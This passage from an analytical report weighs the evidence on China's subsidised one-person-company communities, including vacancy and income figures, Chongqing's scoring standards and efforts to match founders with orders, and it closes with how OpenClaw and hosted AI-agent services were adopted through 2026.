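Counts of companies are even harder to use. The white paper and Yao both cite a 47 percent rise in new one-person companies in the first half of 2025. In the white paper, that figure covers all 2.86 million new single-shareholder companies, and the period ended before OpenClaw existed. Figures for individual sites are more informative. In Chongqing, a large city in the southwest, one community had 55 companies and 109 founders by August, and two others had 43 and 27 companies, according to Shangyou Finance's *首发西部OPC团标 重庆有何深意* (2026). These numbers are small compared with city targets such as Suzhou's goal of 10,000 one-person-company founders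 and specialists by 2028.

### Empty desks and low incomes

The white paper reports that about 30 percent of desks were empty in March in communities in Beijing, Shanghai, Suzhou and Hangzhou. The figure comes from visits by reporters for Xinhua Daily and Cover News, not from a survey, and doesn't cover Wuxi. The original Xinhua Daily article doesn't appear in search results, and the white paper doesn't give the number of sites visited or how the reporters chose them.

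Empty desks are also normal in a new building, and most of the communities in the white paper had appeared only in late 2025 or early 2026. Xinhua's *走进重庆首个街道OPC创业基地* (2026) reported that a Chongqing site with space for more than 250 founders had 31 businesses and just over 100 workers by September, four months after it opened. If each worker used one place, the site was about 40 percent full. A vacancy rate a year after opening would be much better evidence of whether founders want the space.

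The white paper also gives a median monthly income below 7,000 yuan (about $1,000), which it credits to a report on one-person companies by Honghub, an accelerator in Hangzhou. BriefGlance's *China's Solo Founder Boom* (2026), a press release for the Honghub report, leads with the claim that each dollar spent on AI tools replaces $72 of developers' labour. Honghub's business depends on solo founders, so it has a reason to make their prospects look good, which makes its low income figure slightly more believable.

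Still, the white paper doesn't give the sample size or explain how Honghub found its respondents. The survey includes people who run their company on the side, and it isn't clear whether "income" means sales or what founders keep. Several of its other figures are in dollars, so some respondents may have been outside China. The median is best taken as a sign that many founders earn little.

If the figure is roughly right, Wuxi's maximum living allowance of 120,000 yuan equalled more than 17 months of a typical founder's income. Its 300,000-yuan computing cap was far above what most founders spend. The white paper estimates that a growing one-person company pays 500 to 1,500 yuan a month for AI subscriptions and 200 to 800 for cloud services and model calls. The total is 8,400 to 27,600 yuan a year, less than a tenth of the cap. Office space costs up to 1,000 yuan a month, so three years without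 rent would save such a founder at most 36,000 yuan.

Xinhua Credit, a unit of the state news agency's information service, gives the most pessimistic figure, a survival rate below 10 percent for one-person companies, but doesn't state the period it covers. Most of these companies are less than a year old, so the rate can't measure long-term survival, and it may include people who never had a working business.

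### Customers matter more than desks

According to the white paper, founders need orders, cheap computing and easier registration more than a desk, which 96.5 percent of communities already offer. With yearly costs this low, rent is not the main reason founders fail. In the same paper, Bu Anxun of the Jiangsu digital economy federation says the communities are short of founders, resources, professional management, orders and the ability to carry out policies.

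Xinhua Daily found much the same in its August visits. Some operators behaved like landlords subletting a building, focused on filling space and collecting rent. Founders wanted help finding computing power, a place to test their product and a paying customer.

Xinhua Daily's best example is close to what Wuxi wanted to subsidise. A one-person company in Changzhou had built an inspection model that was more than 95 percent accurate on public datasets, but it couldn't find a production line to test it on. The manager of its community asked local business associations, and an electronics factory offered a line that would be idle for a week. The founder brought the equipment there, the model met the factory's standard for finding defects, and the factory signed a trial order. A research grant would not have solved the founder's problem. Wuxi's 20 percent refund for demonstration projects might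 have encouraged the factory to buy, but only after someone had introduced the two. Xinhua Daily adds that such introductions still depend on each operator's contacts.

Later policies tried several ways to create demand. Lin-gang offers up to 1 million yuan a year to outstanding large companies that open their operations to small founders and buy from them, and it aims for more than 100 such openings by 2028. Jiaxing plans to publish a list of work that needs doing and a list of what founders can do, then match them. Xiangcheng announced the same two kinds of list in October. Xinhua reported that Xue Yang, a recent graduate in the Xiongan New Area near Beijing, received an order on her second day in business after her community matched her with a project. A single success in an official report doesn't show how often matching works.

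Chongqing went furthest in changing how officials judge a community. On 19 August the city's software industry association published two standards. One defines a one-person company as a company in which one person makes the decisions and AI carries them out. The other scores communities in five areas. Matching founders with real work carries the most weight, at 28 percent, and communities earn separate points for companies that survive more than six months. Contract values and the share of companies that make a profit also count.

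This is better than counting occupied desks, because an operator can fill desks by letting in any business that wants cheap space. The white paper describes communities doing this with online shops and video makers that use little AI. But an industry association's standards are not binding on their own, and six months is a low threshold. Their effect will depend on whether the city ties money to the scores. In August the city was choosing communities that had met their construction targets to a high standard for awards of 2 million yuan each.

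Chongqing gives founders themselves much less than the March drafts offered, with a one-off subsidy of up to 8,000 yuan and guaranteed loans of up to 500,000. Officials there argue that cities in central and western China can't copy the east's expensive subsidies and have to rely on orders from local industry instead. Projects passed on through one community are worth between tens of thousands of yuan and a little over 100,000. Before costs, two or three of the smaller ones would bring in more than the median founder in the white paper earns in a year.

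If a city's favourite companies buy only to please officials, their orders can become another form of subsidy. Wang reports that Pan Helin, who sits on an industry ministry expert committee, suggested the more modest aim of lowering the cost of doing business and treating all companies equally.

### OpenClaw in China by late 2026

In April, China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) called the surge in OpenClaw's popularity a structural change in how companies use AI. The Straits Times' *So, you want to be a solopreneur* (2026), published on 11 July, describes the craze as something that happened "early in 2026" and treats one-person companies as the continuing trend. The two accounts are compatible, because the use of AI agents can spread while interest in OpenClaw fades.

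The large technology companies pushed their own versions. In April, ByteDance's cloud division offered 10,000 free accounts for ArkClaw, a hosted agent service, to one-person companies and local businesses at an event in Wuhan. In Chongqing, Tencent was promoting its WorkBuddy agent with 27 ready-made skill packages that need no setup. Hosted products like these remove the installation work that Wuxi and Longgang had proposed to subsidise, and give the provider more control over security settings.

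Cost may also have discouraged people from running OpenClaw with expensive foreign models. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, includes a 30 March report on a black market in fraudulently obtained tokens, which users bought to avoid paying full price.

It is unclear how many people in China still use OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies in mid-March, but there is no autumn figure to compare with it. Newspapers' use of the past tense for OpenClaw and its absence from local policies do not prove that use has fallen. A new count could also mislead, because it would leave out a founder who started with OpenClaw in March and switched to ArkClaw in May, but still runs the same business with the same kind of agent.
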